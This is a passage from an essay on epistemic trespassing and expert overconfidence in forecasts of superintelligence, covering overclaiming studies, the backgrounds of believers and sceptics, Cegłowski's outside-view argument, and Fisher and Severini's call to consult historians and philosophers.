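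Kurzweil relied on the third defence when he fitted exponential curves, a method that had worked for computers, to brain scanners and life expectancy. Psychologists have studied when skills carry over like this. In a 1908 experiment, repeated by other researchers in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the experimenters changed the target's depth. The same principle applied at both depths. But children in Brazil who could do calculations while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school.

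People can also carry a skill into a situation where it doesn't apply. Researchers told middle-school students that a ship had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One student who answered 36 explained that adding is what you usually do in problems like this.

Extrapolation also works well for some subjects outside computing. In the 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, simple trends predicted the costs of chemicals and energy as well as those of computer hardware. But life expectancy is not the price of a manufactured product, and Kurzweil had no comparable record to show that his method worked for it. His forecasts about ageing may have been a mistake like the student's, although he could have avoided it by looking up how fast life expectancy was rising.

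Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, so he recommends doing it with colleagues from those fields. They can test an answer and provide what he calls a "right of way". Carlsmith sought such help when he consulted more than 30 experts about the brain's computing power. He also made his estimate conditional on somebody having the right software, and Ballantyne says such conditional claims can stay within an expert's own field.

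The philosophers Levy and Varley are more tolerant. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how. This means taking the experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. Nicoll's satire suggests a similar check, whether the outsider has read what the specialists wrote.

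In his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is especially hard to answer for superintelligence, because nobody has had a superintelligence to study. A neuroscientist can call the forecast a trespass on neuroscience, and a machine-learning researcher can call the neuroscientist's objections a trespass on machine learning.

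### Experiments on overclaiming

Psychologists call it overclaiming when people say they know about things that do not exist. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) tested whether people do this more in subjects where they consider themselves experts. A hundred people rated their general knowledge of personal finance, then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "annualized credit" (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

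The researchers found the same pattern in biology, philosophy and literature. They then warned 49 participants that some terms would be fake. The warning made people more cautious overall, but the self-described experts still overclaimed more than the others (Fradera, 2015, *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*). This suggests that the self-described experts were mistaken about what they knew rather than showing off.

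The five studies had 570 participants altogether. In the last one, the researchers varied how knowledgeable participants felt by giving some an easy quiz about American geography, others a hard quiz and the rest no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography, and were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

These experiments support only part of the idea behind engineer's syndrome. They show that feeling like an expert in a subject leads people to claim false knowledge of it, but not that being an expert in one subject makes people feel like experts in another. The overclaiming stayed within the subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* gives the example of someone who feels expert about personal computers but not about Renaissance art, and who overclaims only about computers.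 On this evidence, an engineer would overclaim about the brain only if he already believed he knew a lot about it, and the diagnosis is supposed to explain why he believes that.

People who actually know more about a topic seem slightly less likely to overclaim about it. The three researchers later found this pattern when they combined 17 studies, according to OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour.

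### Whether engineers are worse than other experts

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, came close to testing technologists outside their field. They gave 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, the same 40 questions, half about the IT industry and half about the university. For each question, people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. In experiments like this, the ranges typically contain the answer only about half the time.

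People were about equally overconfident on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. On the familiar subject, their ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. They gave wider ranges on the unfamiliar subject, so they had some idea that they knew less. The technologists were overconfident, but leaving their own field didn't make them more so, contrary to what the diagnosis implies.

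In another experiment, reported in *Overconfidence and Career Choice* (2016), Schulz and Thöni asked 711 first-year students of different subjects at two Swiss universities to guess the years of five 20th-century events, and then to guess their own rank among the participants. On a scale of 12 ranks, students of political science, law, economics and business placed themselves between 0.8 and 1.4 ranks too high, while humanities students placed themselves 0.8 ranks too low. Engineering students were among the less confident, along with students of medicine and natural science. After adjustment for gender, actual rank and other factors, engineering students were 0.3 ranks more confident than humanities students, a difference well within the margin of error.

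This result counts against the stereotype, and the test is a reasonable one because history is outside an engineer's field. But first-year students have barely begun training as engineers, and Becker blames the syndrome on years of working with designed systems. Schulz and Thöni found no general tendency for confidence to rise with time spent studying a subject. It did rise among natural science students, but with nine subjects, the chance of at least one such result by luck is better than one in three.

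Becker's more specific claim, that programmers expect every problem to have a tidy answer, has some indirect support. *Psychometric Validation of the Scientific Epistemic Beliefs Questionnaire Among Mexican University Students* cites earlier research in which engineering and natural science students often regarded knowledge as more certain than humanities and social science students did. But in its own results, business students were slightly more inclined than engineering students to see scientific knowledge as fixed. And in *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, physicists put their own knowledge of their discipline at 13% on average, compared with 26% for historians and 29% for psychologists.

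None of these studies shows that engineers overrate themselves outside their field more than other experts do. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research from several disciplines, concludes that experts give ranges that are too narrow, however "expert" is defined, but that almost everyone else does too. The same criticism fairly applies to anyone who forecasts a single year for the Singularity, whatever their profession.

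### Who expected superintelligence and who doubted it

The best-known participants in the dispute over superintelligence do not divide mostly into engineers on one side and other professions on the other. One would expect that division if engineering skill led people to predict superintelligence.

| | Expected superintelligence or thought it plausible | Doubted it or thought the forecasts far too early |
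|---|---|---|
| Engineers and computer scientists | Kurzweil, Moravec, Vinge, Legg | Moore, Brooks, Lanier, Allen |
| Others | Good, Bostrom, Chalmers, Yudkowsky | Becker, Myers, Horgan, Hubert Dreyfus |

Gordon Moore is the most awkward case for the diagnosis, because Kurzweil's argument began with the trend that bears Moore's name. In 2008 Moore told a magazine that he didn't expect a singularity, at least for a long time, though he didn't know why he felt that way. Bostrom and Chalmers, who took the idea seriously, are philosophers. Yudkowsky did not go to college, so a critic can call him an amateur but not an expert who has strayed from his field.

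If the diagnosis applies to anyone with technical training, it applies to many of the sceptics too. A defender of the diagnosis could argue that Chalmers and Bostrom both have a technical way of thinking, since Chalmers took his first degree in mathematics and Bostrom studied physics and computational neuroscience. But Becker, one of the sceptics, has a doctorate in astrophysics.

The table lists famous people, not a random sample, so it can't show how common each combination is. Broader comparisons also suggest that a forecaster's background makes little difference. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for human-level AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median dates of experts and superforecasters were only three years apart.

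### Cegłowski's case for judging the believers

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, defended judging an idea partly by the people who hold it. In an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he distinguished two ways of responding to a strange but persuasive argument. His example was a group of people in robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you examine their reasons, and after an hour you might be convinced. If you take the outside view, you notice that they wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they belong to a cult.

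He thought the outside view was useful because clever people can argue others into almost anything. He borrowed this point from the rationalist writer Scott Alexander, who had read a series of crackpot histories as a young man and found each one convincing. Because they contradicted one another, Alexander decided he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced.

Cegłowski did examine the reasons for expecting superintelligence, especially Bostrom's. He accepted that minds are physical and that human intelligence is probably not the highest possible. But he doubted that intelligence is one quantity that a machine could keep increasing, and argued that it depends on a whole civilisation. He said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. He also pointed out that AI was succeeding through huge amounts of data and fairly simple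 neural networks, which contained no part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. He was right about how AI would advance. But METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up AI research by helping to design and train the next network, without directly adjusting its own.

His outside arguments were about how the belief affects people. He said it makes them grandiose, because an engineer who thinks trillions of future lives depend on AI will consider nothing else worth working on. He also said it rewards outlandish ideas and gives rich men an excuse to take over the world before a machine does.

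Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument nine years earlier, in the essay "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence". He reasoned that flying-saucer cults would exist whether or not there were aliens, so the cults are not evidence against aliens. He added that even the best ideas attract foolish supporters, and that an honest critic answers the strongest supporters. The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. Shane Legg formed his view of AGI after reading one of Kurzweil's books, and has one of the better forecasting records so far.

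The origin of a belief can still matter. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychology paper, describes a form of argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane. A debunker identifies what caused a belief and adds that this cause would have operated whether or not the belief was true. If both points are right, the belief is unjustified, though it could still be true.

Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and then a specialist predicts it. If the specialist would make that prediction 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate to 63%. If you then learn that the specialist would have predicted AGI whatever the evidence, you should go back to 30%, but you have no reason to go lower.

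The outside view of an idea also changes with who holds it. In 2016 Cegłowski described superintelligence as a worry of Silicon Valley investors and excitable programmers, though he acknowledged that Stephen Hawking shared it. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science, signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. Fisher and Severini note that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General responded by telling the world to take the warnings seriously. Someone who relied on the outside view would have had to become much more worried between 2016 and 2023, even if the arguments in Bostrom's book had not improved.

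### When a speaker's background is fair evidence

A speaker's background matters most when the audience can't check the argument, as is often the case for jurors. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that jurors can often recognise a trespassing witness by their credentials and track record, and should then give the testimony less weight. It also argues that witnesses can't avoid the charge of trespassing merely by saying they are not speaking as experts.

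The public was in much the same position when the two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. Their work is good evidence that they know how current models behave, but weaker evidence that they know how governments or economies would respond. Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic, so METR's record and independence from the company matter a great deal. But readers can check Kurzweil's arithmetic, and compare his formula with the price of computers, without knowing who he is.

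Cegłowski began his talk with an example of justified trust. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Most people could not have checked this, but the physicists were working with laws they understood fairly well. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how intelligence arises from training. Listeners therefore have less reason to defer to them about superintelligence, whether they predict it or dismiss it, than there was to defer to nuclear physicists about the bomb.

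The critics should face the same test. Cegłowski compared the present understanding of the mind to 17th-century alchemy. But he claimed that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and used this against Bostrom's idea that a highly intelligent machine might pursue a very simple goal. If nobody understands minds any better than alchemists understood matter, he had little basis for that claim. Becker made a mistake about the speed of home computers, but he took his questions about chips to Tsu-Jae King Liu and his questions about neurons to Michael Hendricks, as Ballantyne recommends.

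### Religion, death and money

Other critics explain the forecasts by religious instincts. Cegłowski called the belief in superintelligence a religion for people who don't believe in God, because they imagine building one. He counted four ways in which it offers eternal life:

- A friendly AI invents medicine that keeps the body young.
- It scans people's brains and runs them on a computer.
- It reconstructs the dead from records and other people's memories.
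- If the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it restores people from a backup.

Kurzweil has said much that these critics can cite. Fisher and Severini report that he has called the Singularity humanity's destiny and predicted that intelligence will spread from Earth and saturate the universe. When the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini list Bostrom among the writers who object to this side of Kurzweil's work.

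In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil replied to the charge that he hadn't been looking for an alternative to religion, and had begun studying trends so that his inventions would reach the market when the technology was ready. This is plausible, since an inventor needs to know what computers will cost in three years, but it doesn't explain why he extended the curves to the whole universe. The forecasts' resemblance to religion doesn't establish what caused it either, since any machine far more capable than people would have some of the powers that people attribute to gods. And if forecasts of paradise and of extinction both count as religious, it's hard to think of a forecast about superintelligence that wouldn't.

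Fear of death is a more specific explanation, but Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of it in the dates forecasters gave. It also doesn't explain the views of Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including him. It better explains Kurzweil's repeatedly postponed predictions about ageing. Gains in life expectancy gave him no grounds for these predictions, so it is reasonable to suspect that he wanted them to be true.

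Kurzweil's date of 2045 follows from the growth rate he assumed and the threshold he chose. Someone with no fear of death who used the same figures would get the same year, so those figures can explain his mistake without any discussion of his motives.

People on every side accuse their opponents of wanting money. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, divides those who warn about AI into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists, by which he means chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI companies and might profit from less regulation, so his argument applies to him too. Money may well explain why companies publicise some forecasts and not others, but it is a poor explanation of where the forecasts came from, because Good in 1965, Vinge in 1993 and the 17-year-old Yudkowsky in 1996 had no AI company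 to profit from.

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how audiences treat someone with credentials in one subject as an authority on related ones. Courts, governments and journalists want an immediate answer, and an expert who admits to being unsure may suffer professionally, while one who answers confidently gains credit even when wrong. If so, an engineer's apparent arrogance may partly result from journalists inviting back the experts who sound confident. Well-known sceptics face the same pressure when journalists ask them about the latest model.

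Money and competition can also help make a forecast true. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superhuman intelligence would be so great that people would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini add that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Investors would not have paid for the rapid growth of AI training runs if they had expected AI to stall. Here, rich people's belief in a forecast is evidence about what will happen, even if they believe it for bad reasons.

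### Fisher and Severini on whose expertise matters

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think the two sides differ less in what they know about computers than in how they see history. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists", and divide both them and the sceptics into strong and weak groups. Strong transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak sceptics such as Modis accept long-range forecasting but prefer a different curve. Strong sceptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

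According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the dispute has to take a position on three questions, and science cannot prove any of the answers:

- Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
- How far ahead can anyone predict technology?
- Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold up progress, more slowly, or at about the same rate?

Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't settle these questions. Philosophers have disagreed about the first for decades. John Searle and Colin McGinn argued against non-biological intelligence, while Bostrom and Chalmers think it possible. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood more than in technical judgement, and that he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini therefore want governments to consult philosophers of history and science, epistemologists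 and political theorists as well as computer scientists. They also blame universities for these people's absence from the debate, because academics have tended to dismiss questions about the very long run, especially when people in the technology industry ask them.

Fisher and Severini's argument works well against Kurzweil's chart of milestones and Modis's reply to it. Both men were fitting curves to the history of the universe, and a historian could have told them that the result depends on which events they chose. The argument works less well against short-range forecasts. Fisher and Severini say that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must argue that history follows a steady pattern over the long term and that technology will keep growing exponentially. But a forecaster who extends METR's time horizons to 2027 doesn't need a theory of history, because the trend has to last only about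 another year.

Some of their questions are also easier to investigate than they suggest. They ask whether innovation outpaces its bottlenecks, which is close to the economists' question of whether research gets harder faster than researchers become more productive. Bloom and colleagues, whom they cite, measured this for several industries. They also ask whether a machine can be intelligent, but a forecast of what machines will be able to do can be right whatever the answer. Even if Searle denied that an AI understood a theorem it had proved, a computer-checked proof would be no less correct.

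Consulting more kinds of experts would not guarantee better forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament came from many backgrounds, and they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics even more than the AI specialists did. Historians could still help with questions that machine-learning researchers have no training in, such as how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors. But historians who predicted the date of AGI on their own would also be outside their expertise, and would need someone who works with chips or neural networks to check their assumptions.
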